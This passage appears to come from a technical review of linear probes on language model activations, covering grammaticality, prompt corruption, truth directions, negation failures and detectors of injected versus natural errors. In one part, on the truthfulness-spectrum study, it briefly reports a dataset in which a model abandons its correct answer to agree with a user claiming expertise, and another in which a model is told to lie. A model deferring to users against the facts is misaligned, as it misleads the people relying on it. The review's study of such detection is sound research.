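When both sentences express the same message, subtracting one line from the other removes $\log P(m)$ and leaves only the penalty for errors. A shared feature cancels from the difference of class means in the same way. Unrelated sentences express different messages, and a common message with an error can easily be more probable than a rare message without one. GPT-2, for instance, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

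Hu and colleagues found the pattern they predicted in GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. Both models ranked about 80% of minimal pairs correctly, but when the researchers pooled the sentences, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even after they corrected the scores for length or word frequency. A probe that read only string probability should therefore do about as badly on BLiMP as string probability does. The probe trained on random damage does better, so it must read something besides probability, though it may read probability too.

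*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, by Li and Kim, describes a more direct test. They fitted difference-of-means probes to the final layer of 25 models, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For one set of probes, they reversed the usual relation between grammar and probability by drawing the grammatical examples from the least probable 20% of sentences and the ungrammatical examples from the most probable 20%. They then tested each probe on a benchmark dataset not used to fit it. A probe that relied on probability would learn from these examples to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, so it should score at or below chance on ordinary test sentences.

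Accuracy hardly changed. Compared with probes fitted on a random selection, it fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in some models it rose, by up to 6.12 points. Strengthening the link between grammar and probability, by using probable grammatical and improbable ungrammatical sentences, didn't help much and changed accuracy by between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Reversing this link made a noticeable number of previously successful probes fail only in the smallest models.

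Li and Kim's results are strong evidence that a linear probe can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without relying on string probability. The evidence is weaker for probes trained on random damage, because Li and Kim used grammar benchmarks, where the errors are small and controlled. Nobody seems to have retrained a probe on improbable intact sentences and probable damaged ones. Such a dataset would be easy to build from lightly shuffled everyday phrases and intact sentences full of rare names.

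Li and Kim's other experiments make it less likely that their probes detect general oddness. In 40 of the BLiMP datasets, annotations mark the word at which a sentence becomes ungrammatical. Probes on that word or on the final punctuation mark worked, but probes on the token just before the error detected nothing beyond noise. The successful probes also transferred between error types. When Li and Kim excluded all tests on the error type a probe was fitted on, the share of successes at the final token fell by only 2.2% on average.

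They also tested whether a grammar probe responds to other things that make sentences more or less acceptable, such as plausibility, truth and how easy a scene is to imagine. They counted a probe as successful if it beat a probe fitted on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. Grammar probes succeeded in 11.2% of tests on these other properties, compared with 55.9% of tests on grammar. To remove this small overlap, they subtracted from each grammar direction the component it shared with the directions for the other properties, and the probes worked about as well as before. As a check, they instead subtracted the average of 26 other grammar directions, and the probes could no longer tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

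### Detecting damage and predicting recovery

In some applications, the probe is meant to detect damage itself. Real prompts contain scanning errors, typos and missing words, and models often answer correctly anyway. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained one probe to detect whether a prompt was corrupted and another to predict whether the model would answer the corrupted prompt correctly.

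The study used five chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and three kinds of questions: multiple-choice science, multiple-choice common sense, and reading comprehension. Its alterations deleted words, replaced words with function words such as "the" and "of", scrambled the letters inside words, or added irrelevant sentences such as "Fish swim." Adding sentences leaves the original words intact, so it isn't damage in the strict sense. Severity ranged from 10 to 100% of the length of the text being altered. The study left the answer choices unchanged, along with anything else needed to keep the correct answer the same.

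Corruption was easy to detect. On the science questions, the average AUROC across the four methods was already between 0.95 and 0.97 after the first layer, and it later reached at least 0.99 in all but the smallest model. But a probe could use several superficial cues to detect corruption. Deletion shortens the prompt, added sentences lengthen it, and the replacement words and irrelevant sentences come from fixed lists that a probe could learn to recognise.

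The effect of the corruption type is clearer in the two small models that Garg and Beck trained from scratch on number sequences. After the first layer of the larger model, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 at detecting sequences in which some numbers had been replaced by 0. When the replacements came from the sequence's own range, the AUROC was only 0.60 after the first layer and rose to 0.84 by the seventh. A zero stands out anywhere in these sequences, whereas a wrong number in the right range stands out mainly by comparison with its neighbours, which seems to take the model several layers. Both probes would count as corruption detectors, although the one for zeros could work by recognising a single token.

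The recovery probe's positives are corrupted prompts that the model answers correctly, and its negatives are corrupted prompts that it gets wrong. Since both sets are corrupted, the probe can't separate them just by detecting corruption. It can still separate them by how severe the corruption is, because models fail more often when more of the prompt is damaged.

Suppose a model answers 90% of lightly damaged prompts correctly and 30% of heavily damaged ones, with equal numbers of each. Lightly damaged prompts make up three quarters of those it answers correctly and one eighth of those it gets wrong. A probe that detected only whether the damage was light or heavy would predict success with an AUROC of 0.81. Among prompts with the same severity, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it detects nothing about the individual question.

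The type of corruption causes the same problem, since deleting words does more harm than adding irrelevant sentences. Garg and Beck therefore also trained and tested recovery probes separately for each combination of corruption type and severity. Within these combinations, the cosine between the activations for the corrupted sequence and for its clean original alone predicted recovery well in the small models, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.95. In the chat models, the cosine was less reliable, and a linear probe on the full activation did better.

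Prompts matched for type and severity of corruption can still differ in how hard their questions are. In the chat models, Garg and Beck count a corrupted prompt as recovered if the model's answer overlaps enough with the correct one. A question that the model would have got wrong even without the corruption can then count as a failure to recover, so a probe might predict failure partly by recognising hard questions. Testing only questions that the model answers correctly when they are clean would remove that possibility.

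Their main practical result pools all the severities. A first-layer probe, which needs no clean copy of the prompt, predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.749 to 0.797, depending on the model. Flagging the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk caught 16 to 33% of all failures. Some of this performance may come from detecting how damaged a prompt is, which matters little for an alarm because heavily damaged prompts really are riskier. But the pooled figure doesn't measure how well the probe distinguishes recoverable from unrecoverable prompts with the same amount of damage, and the alarm could be much less useful where most prompts are about equally damaged.

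## Altered statements and probes for truth

A false sentence can be well formed, so a probe for truth needs negatives that are as fluent as its positives. Researchers usually make them by filling a template with the wrong name. Marks and Tegmark took a list of large cities and wrote a true and a false statement for each, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China", for instance, would not be mostly true. A probe therefore can't classify the statements from the city or the country alone, and has to use something about the pair.

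The swap changes other properties besides truth. "Paris" and "France" often occur together in training text, so a sentence that joins them is more plausible. Marks and Tegmark found that the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for the cities and 0.95 for a set of statements about what Spanish words mean in English. A probe that detected only plausibility could do very well on both sets.

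Putting "not" into every statement reverses the correlation, to −0.63 for the cities and −0.89 for the Spanish words. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still gives France the highest probability of any country, although that ending makes the sentence false. Changing a statement's *polarity* (whether it affirms or denies something) can therefore separate truth from properties that usually accompany it.

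### Truth and association in four sentences

Suppose a model computes two numbers for each statement, with equal and uncorrelated noise. The first is $tT$, where $T$ is $+1$ if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false. The second is $aA$, where $A$ is $+1$ if the city and country it names belong together and $-1$ if they don't. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmed statements gets weights proportional to $(t, a)$, so its score is proportional to $t^2T + a^2A$.

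| Statement | Truth, $T$ | Association, $A$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (affirmed, true) | +1 | +1 | $t^2 + a^2$ |
| Paris is in Japan. (affirmed, false) | −1 | −1 | $-t^2 - a^2$ |
| Paris is not in Japan. (negated, true) | +1 | −1 | $t^2 - a^2$ |
| Paris is not in France. (negated, false) | −1 | +1 | $a^2 - t^2$ |

The two signs always agree in the affirmed sentences, so collecting more of these sentences can't show which property the probe relies on. The signs disagree in the negated sentences, where the probe's ranking depends on which property is stronger in the activations. If $t$ is larger, the probe still tends to rank true statements above false ones. If $a$ is larger, it tends to do the reverse, and if the two are equal, its AUROC is 0.5. Training on equal numbers of affirmed and negated statements solves the problem in this example, because $A$ then averages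 zero in both classes and the probe gives it no weight.

The same arithmetic gives the angle between the direction that separates affirmed statements, $(t, a)$, and the one that separates negated statements, $(t, -a)$. Its cosine is

$$\frac{t^2 - a^2}{t^2 + a^2}$$

which rises from −1 through 0 to 1 as truth becomes stronger relative to association. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers the city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions, around layer 12 the two directions were roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up. They suggest that the model first computes something like "close association" and only later a more general notion of truth.

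"Association" is a loose name for whatever has the same value in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It could be how often "Paris" and "France" occur together, or the model's recall that Paris is in France, before the model has taken "not" into account. Negation doesn't separate these two, although the second is much closer to knowledge.

### Probes that failed on negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) revealed the problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt a truth probe that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier that year, using activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30b. These probes were small neural networks, so they could have learned more complicated boundaries than a linear probe.

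The probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic absent from their training data. Their accuracy was between 37 and 41% on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing, and between 43 and 56% on negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

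They then added the affirmed versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negations from the other topic. Accuracy rose only to between 53 and 63%, but the training sets were very lopsided. For the test on scientific facts, there were 550 negated company statements and about 16,000 statements from the original, mostly affirmed datasets. In the two-number example, that share of negations (3.3%) would reduce the probe's weight on association by only about 7%. A neural network may not behave like a difference of means, but the experiment doesn't show what a balanced training set would have achieved.

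Marks and Tegmark adopted the negations and paired each set of affirmed statements with a negated set of the same size. For the cities, this improved the probes' average accuracy on the other datasets, mostly because they became better at classifying negated Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark also paired number comparisons with their opposites, such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "Sixty-one is smaller than fifty-four". Here the counterpart of association is whether the larger or the smaller number comes first. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two sets, so the order of the numbers was a more prominent feature than truth. In LLaMA-2-70B, they separated in the same direction.

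Training on both kinds of comparison also helped on datasets unrelated to numbers. In the two larger models, the resulting probes classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The comparisons and the translations have no obvious words or topics in common, but they could share plausibility, since plausibility and truth nearly coincide in the Spanish set.

To test whether truth probes might be detecting plausibility instead, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that was neither true nor false. They generated passages with LLaMA-13B, ended each with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, and trained probes to tell the two endings apart. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. So linear probes can find a direction for plausibility in the model's activations,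 but that direction doesn't reliably separate true statements from false ones.

The interventions separate truth from plausibility less clearly. Adding the difference-of-means direction from likely and unlikely text pushed LLaMA-2-13B towards calling false Spanish translations true with a strength of 0.70, close to the 0.77 for the direction from the city statements. Marks and Tegmark measured both effects on the Spanish statements, so it isn't clear whether the model was responding to truth or plausibility. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from properties such as "commonly believed".

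### Is the fault in the probe or in the model?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the negation failures come from the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmed statements about six topics and tested them on the corresponding negations. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned version of that last model. The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models.

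Success here means an AUROC above 0.5, which is far too low for a usable detector. The threshold is still meaningful in the two-number example, where truth becomes stronger than association at 0.5. Bao and colleagues trained only on affirmed statements in this experiment, so the failure with Llama-2-7B doesn't show whether a probe trained on both affirmed and negated statements would find a common direction in that model.

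They also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained the same probes on statements about animals. AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the original probes detected something the model had learned in training. This could still be association, which a model also has to learn.

The layer matters as much as the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmed city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on held-out affirmed statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negations was close to 0, so they almost always ranked false negations above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements ranked the negations well.

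To find out why, Poulis and colleagues used a method from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is Universal* (2024), which describes two directions. The general direction ($T$ in the table) separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements, while the other ($A$) reverses when "not" appears. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more.

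Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture from that work as one stage of a transition across layers. Bao and colleagues also probed Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-trained version at layers 12 and 13, which may be why their probes still failed on two topics in those models. Depth can't explain everything, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used some of their model's last layers and still got reversed results.

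### Statements about places that don't exist

The negatives so far have all been false statements, but a model may also be given statements it has no basis for judging. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) wrote several thousand of these using invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They labeled them "neither" because a model is very unlikely to have learned anything for or against them.

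When a probe is trained on true and false statements, its training data contains no statements with invented names, so nothing in training determines how it will score them. Training a probe on true statements against everything else includes many of these statements, all labeled 0. Suppose that $T$ is 1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for invented ones, and that $K$ is 1 if the names are familiar and 0 if they aren't. With equal noise and as many false as invented statements, the difference of means gives the first probe weights of $(2, 0)$ on $(T, K)$ and a threshold of 0, and the second probe weights of $(1.5, 0.5)$ and a threshold of 0.75.

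| Statement | $(T, K)$ | True versus false | True versus everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia. | (1, 1) | 2, accepts | 2, accepts |
| Riga is in Estonia. | (−1, 1) | −2, rejects | −1, rejects |
| Staakess is in Marbate. | (0, 0) | 0, on the threshold | 0, rejects |

The second probe classifies all three correctly, but its score depends on familiarity as well as truth. A true statement about an obscure town would score lower than a true one about Riga.

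The table favors the first probe by placing invented statements exactly on the threshold, where the probe could at least return an uncertain result. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave real probes that option by calibrating three kinds of true-versus-false probe to return a set of possible labels, and counting any result other than a single label as "neither". Across 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, these probes often labelled invented statements confidently as true or false. This suggests that such statements don't reliably fall halfway between true and false ones in real activations.

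Their alternative combines three probes: true against the rest, false against the rest, and neither against the rest. It did substantially better, as expected, since only the new probes were trained on invented statements. Their preferred version also looks for the most informative tokens in a sentence. But a plain three-class probe reading only the last token did about as well on that token, so the extra class probably accounts for much of the improvement.

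Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites. If the true-against-the-rest and false-against-the-rest directions lay on one line, their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they span, would be 1. It was 1.73 for the plain probe and 1.93 for the preferred version. The choice of negatives alone could produce much of this excess over 1. In the example above, truth and falsehood are exact opposites along $T$, yet the two probe directions are $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(-1.5, 0.5)$, with a cosine of −0.8. Both point towards familiar names because both probes have the invented statements among their negatives. If familiarity were three times as strong, the directions would be perpendicular.

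The preferred version gives the true and false probes another shared set of negatives, the opening words of each sentence ("The city of Riga is in"). That may be why its directions are less opposed than the plain probe's. Because of these shared negatives, comparing the directions is a weak test of whether truth and falsehood are opposites.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested the directions by intervention. They shifted the activation just before the country's name and measured how much more this affected the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. The normalised effect was 0.439 for their true-against-the-rest direction and 0.155 for the difference of means between true and false statements. However, Bürger and colleagues' method reached 0.411 without any invented statements in its training data. It models polarity separately, which may matter more for steering than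 the third class does.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to varying a probe's negatives while keeping its main positives. They added familiar fictional statements, such as one placing the cartoon city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from all other statements, then retrained it after moving one group, either fictional or invented, from the negatives to the positives. Across 21 models, the retrained probe rejected a median of less than 2% of the true statements about cities that the first probe had accepted, less than 4% for medicines and less than 8% for word definitions.

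So the probe can learn to classify a new group as positive while still classifying most of its original positives correctly. However, the true statements were labeled positive throughout, and Dies and colleagues counted only how many of them the probe stopped classifying as positive. A retrained probe could do well on this measure and still accept more false statements.

### Harder tasks and different prompts

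Naming the wrong country is a simple alteration. Poulis and colleagues studied statements that take more steps to check. They wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" and made false versions by changing the number. They also wrote equations with one, two or three operations and made false versions with answers that were off by at most 10.

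At layer 25, the probe trained on plain city statements transferred well to negations and to pairs of statements joined by "and", but did much worse on counting over five cities. Training on a slightly harder task didn't help. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about correctness that the direction of the probe trained on lists of two did not capture.

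Poulis and colleagues attribute the break to the need to keep track of intermediate results. They note that longer statements are another possible cause. The way statements are made false also changes, because a wrong count leaves every city and country in place and so removes the cue of a mismatched pair. But mismatched pairs can't be the only cue the tasks share, since a probe trained on one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simpler kinds of city statement. Probes trained on two-step equations transferred only weakly to those statements.

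When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for the simple city tasks became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Probes trained without the question failed at some layers when it was present. Transfer between tasks improved, however. With an instruction in the prompt, the one-step equation probe reached 1.0 on the simpler city statements and the two-step probe reached 0.96, though transfer to harder tasks remained poor. Schouten and colleagues (2025), whose work Poulis and colleagues summarise, also found that a premise placed before a statement can change how a probe classifies it.

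### One truth direction or several

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have a general truth direction. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four. This is good evidence for a shared direction, because the association between a city and its country is of little use for judging whether an inference is valid or an action is right.

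Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely transferred to two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

The second failure is partly due to the labels, which are reversed in that dataset, so a perfect detector of factual truth would score 0. A score of 0.55 means that the probes followed neither the facts nor the instruction closely. Conversely, a probe trained on the role-play data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

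Training the model as a chat assistant seems to be part of the reason probes for ordinary truth do poorly on the answers that deferred to the user. Their AUROC on this dataset was 0.74 in the original 70B model and 0.62 after that training. Even 0.74 is mediocre, so the chat training can't be the whole explanation.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each. They take this as evidence that a general direction exists and that probes trained on a single kind of truth fail to find it. The inference is reasonable, but a probe trained on a mixture can also do well by combining several narrower cues, each useful for a different dataset, as the mixture-trained probe in the earlier example combined relevance and intactness.

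Ying and colleagues therefore looked for more than one such direction. After fitting the joint probe, they removed its direction from the activations and fitted another, and repeated this several times. Each of the first five directions worked on all the datasets. Once they had removed the general directions, probes trained on a single kind of truth still did well on that kind but fell towards chance on the others. They conclude that there are both general and specific directions, which would explain why studies with different training sets have reached different conclusions about truth probes.

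In their steering experiments, pushing the activations along one of the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction may carry information that a probe can detect but the model makes little use of. That need not matter for detecting falsehoods, but it weakens the case that a probe trained on many kinds of truth has found what the model itself uses to judge them.

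## Injected errors and the errors a model makes itself

The false statements in truth datasets come from templates, and researchers often build wrong calculations and wrong answers in a similar way. Inserting an error is convenient because the researcher knows where it is and can compare the same text with and without it. But someone monitoring a model in use wants to catch the mistakes the model makes by itself, which may be quite different from inserted ones.

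*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts collections of errors by origin. In a natural collection, people label errors a model made while doing its normal task. In a semi-natural collection, the model also makes the errors, but researchers provoke them, for instance by withholding a text the model needs. In a synthetic collection, researchers create the errors by editing correct text or having a model write wrong answers. Belikova and Rykov warn that a detector's score on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. They base this warning on how the collections are built and do not test it.

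### How a near-perfect probe could miss natural errors

The two-feature examples extend easily to this case. Suppose that inserting an error changes two numbers in the activation. One reflects the error itself and rises by 1. The other reflects some trace of the editing, such as an unusual number, and rises by 3. Both have uncorrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference of means gives weights of $(1, 3)$. For weights $w$ and a shift $s$ between the two groups being compared,

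$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot s}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For inserted errors, $s$ is $(1,3)$ and the AUROC is 0.99.

A natural error raises the first number by 1 and does not change the second. The same probe then has an AUROC of 0.59. A probe that used only the first number would reach 0.76, so the activations do contain information about natural errors, but the original probe loses most of it because the second number now adds only noise to its score. In practice, the severity of this problem depends on how strong the editing traces are.

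### Wrong values in multi-step arithmetic

Goel and colleagues wrote a program that generates 500 word problems with two to four steps, about quantities such as prices, rates and percentages. For each problem, the program writes the assistant's worked steps twice, once correctly and once with an error in one step. It makes five kinds of error: adding 1 to the right value, using the wrong operation, confusing units such as minutes and hours, multiplying by 10, and using 100 − *p* percent where the problem calls for *p* percent. No language model writes any of the steps, so the correct versions are as artificial as the wrong ones.

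The best probes had AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.997 in five setups (four models, one run both with and without extended reasoning). Each wrong version shares its question with a correct one, so a probe cannot separate them by difficulty. But Goel and colleagues point out that the wrong value still differs from the correct one, so digits, units, magnitude and length correlate with the label.

One of Goel and colleagues' own results suggests that these cues are strong. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the average of all tokens already had an AUROC of about 0.91 before the first layer, where that average reflects little more than which tokens occur and how often. The model has not processed anything at that point, so the result is better understood as a high text-only baseline. Goel and colleagues instead attribute it to later tokens that carry the effects of the model's processing.

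At the last token, the probe starts at chance, and the first layer alone raises its AUROC by 0.38 to 0.41, to about 0.9. That is roughly the level of the averaged tokens, as one would expect if the first layer's attention mostly collected information from earlier in the text. The remaining rise to about 0.99 is better evidence that the model's computation adds something. Goel and colleagues also compared the probe with six other signals, such as the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, and the best reached only 0.57 to 0.69. But those signals measure how uncertain the model is about what it writes, so they don't measure how much the text it reads reveals.

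In a more demanding test, Goel and colleagues trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth, leaving out each kind in turn. AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every kind in every setup. It was 1.00 for unit errors and for values ten times too large. Errors that added 1 were the hardest to detect in four of the five setups, with AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96, and AUROC reached 0.99 in the fifth.

So the probe does more than recognise separate signs of each kind of error, but it could still use a cue that several kinds share. The program draws its prices, rates and percentages from fixed lists, so the same correct values may recur in many problems, and a value that rarely appears in correct versions could indicate an error of any kind. Repeating the test on averaged token embeddings from before the first layer would show how much of the transfer such a cue explains.

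Testing on an unseen kind of edit still tests only on edited text. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) allowed for this when training a vision-language model to prefer physically consistent descriptions over ones with a single inserted violation, such as a reversed force. He evaluated the model on both unseen kinds of violation and errors that models made naturally. Goel and colleagues' test corresponds to the first of these evaluations.

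They came closest to studying the model's own errors in an experiment on error correction. Under one policy, the model rewrote any step that the probe flagged. The share of error traces that the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but the final answers barely improved. The remaining flags are on text that the model wrote itself, so they would help show whether the probe detects the model's own errors if we knew which rewritten steps were wrong.

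### Predicting whether an error spoils the answer

The same probes could not predict whether a planted error would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). Goel and colleagues regard the contrast with near-perfect detection as their main finding.

The choice of negatives accounts for much of Goel and colleagues' result. As in Garg and Beck's recovery test, the positives and negatives both contain errors, so detecting an error can't separate them. But Garg and Beck trained a separate probe for that test, whereas Goel and colleagues reused their error detector. Their result is a useful warning against treating a detected error as a prediction of failure, but it doesn't show that the activations lack information about failure.

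The labels also make the task harder. A text counts as a failure only if the model answers wrongly with the error and correctly without it. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23 to 31% of the error-free problems, so failures can make up at most that share of the cases. Under the study's formula, the negatives include both cases where the model recovers from the error and problems it gets wrong either way. A probe trained to predict failure would therefore have to separate a fairly small group from a mixed one.

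### Edited answers and freely written answers

Answers to open questions can be wrong in more varied ways than answers to arithmetic problems, but the way they were constructed can also reveal which ones are wrong. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods on six question-answering datasets, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. In four of the datasets, the model reads answers it did not write. One of these is HaluEval, whose wrong answers are synthetic.

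A baseline that compares the words of the wrong answer with those of the reference answer had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without using any activations. A detector in use would not have the reference answer, so the baseline isn't a fair competitor, but its score shows that wording alone is nearly enough to predict the labels.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's linear probe, DRIFT, uses the differences between activations at four upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but 0.62 when they repeated the experiment with answers that the model wrote freely. Some of that drop may be because natural errors are harder to detect, whatever the wording. Also, not all probes detect a cue in the text. A version of Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe, here a logistic regression on the last token at a single layer, scored only 0.54 on the supplied answers.

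Another of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's methods needs no labelled errors. It makes a copy of each response with a name swapped, a number changed, a negation flipped or what they call a boundary violation, and trains a classifier on the difference between the activations for the original and the copy. The classifier is a small neural network, so its results are only indirect evidence about linear probes. They tested it on RAGTruth and TruthfulQA. In RAGTruth, human experts marked errors in answers written from retrieved documents. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and it comes with true and false answers.

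| Edits used in training | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| Changed numbers | 0.531 | 0.651 |
| Flipped negations | 0.538 | 0.665 |
| Boundary violations | 0.529 | 0.659 |
| All four | 0.571 | 0.710 |

The differences between single kinds of edit are too small to rank them, but training on all four helped on both collections. The earlier example shows one possible reason. If the four kinds of edit leave different traces that are equally strong and equally frequent, each trace gets a quarter of its former weight in the difference of means, while the error keeps its full weight. In the example, this raises the AUROC on natural errors from 0.59 to 0.65. More kinds of edit would dilute the traces further, provided that the traces differ.

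The TruthfulQA figures are doubtful because the study reports 0.710 for this method but lists it as 0.54 in the main table. The two figures for HaluEval are even further apart, at 0.54 and 0.970. If the lower values are correct, training on edits taught the classifier almost nothing useful for either dataset.

RAGTruth contains natural errors, but it doesn't settle the question either. DRIFT and the truth probe, both trained on RAGTruth's expert labels, scored 0.47 and 0.46. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none significantly beat chance, although their table also lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. If probes trained on natural labels also fail, the edit-trained classifier's weak result can't be attributed to its synthetic training. One reason for the general failure may be that RAGTruth is a fixed set of responses that Llama-3.3-70B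 probably did not write, which would make the natural errors another model's.

HaluBench, a collection of answers from several fields labeled by an automated judge, allows a better comparison because some probes work on it. The classifier trained on edits scored 0.68, below the word-comparison baseline at 0.77 and both DRIFT and the truth probe at 0.91. However, DRIFT and the truth probe were trained on other HaluBench examples, so their training data matched the test data in topic and format as well as in the kind of error.

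Hussain and Kantarcioglu's crossed test separates those advantages a little. DRIFT scored 0.725 on HaluBench when trained on HaluEval, not far below the 0.804 it reached in the same experiment when trained on HaluBench itself. When trained on RAGTruth, it scored 0.307, so it tended to rank the answers backwards. Training on natural errors therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, at least when the probe can't detect those errors even in their own collection. DRIFT scores lower on its own training collections in the crossed test than in the main table, so the crossed test's scores are best compared only with each other.

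### A model's own wrong solutions

Researchers can avoid traces of editing by training probes on solutions that the model wrote itself. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had nine models solve 100 mathematics problems step by step. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token. In one wrong solution, the model correctly calculated that a farmer collects 260 litres of milk a day, but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly amount. Goel and colleagues' program also replaces one value with another, but here the model chose the wrong value.

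In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training problems, AUROC ranged from 0.669 to 0.977 and exceeded 0.9 for five of the models. Yuan and colleagues also tested five models on 200 separate problems, where AUROC ranged from 0.724 to 0.956. AUROC for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on the separate problems. Such a drop isn't surprising with only 100 training problems and a choice of layers.

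In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe also used the activation at the end of the first step to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a warning that is not visible in the text. The probe's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.634 to 0.840. The comparison is also uneven, because the activation reflects the problem as well as the first step, while the text classifier was given only the step. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting hard problems.

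Planted errors don't have this weakness, since the same problem appears with and without the error. To check for it, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The gap between their average probe scores was 0.55 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, so those models' probes detect more than the difficulty of the problem. But the gap was only 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B, although the text of the paper gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83. For a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, it was −0.30, which is in the wrong direction but not statistically significant. Each comparison uses the 13 to 24 problems that the model solved in some attempts and not in others.

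If the scores have roughly bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, dividing the gap by $\sqrt{2}$ and applying $\Phi$ gives an approximate AUROC for solutions to the same problem. Two of the models also appear in Goel and colleagues' study:

| Model | Planted errors | Own solutions, different problems | Own solutions, same problem (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.65 |
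| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.811 | 0.69 |

The columns come from different problems and probes, so the table doesn't measure transfer. It does suggest that a model's own errors are much harder to detect than planted ones when the probe can't use problem difficulty. The earlier arithmetic can produce this pattern. If wrong solutions raise an error feature by 1 and a difficulty feature by 2, a difference-of-means probe has an AUROC of 0.94 across problems and 0.62 within one problem. Training on natural errors removes the traces of editing, but it can introduce another shortcut, such as problem difficulty.

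How well the probes worked also depended on the subject. Yuan and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained probes on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and got AUROCs of 0.54 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B. Probes trained on ARC-Challenge itself reached 0.54 and 0.69 on held-out questions. The larger model's activations therefore contained information about errors in science questions that the mathematics-trained probe did not detect. If a probe trained on planted errors failed on natural errors in a different subject, it would be hard to tell which change caused the failure.

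### Synthetic training that worked on authentic errors

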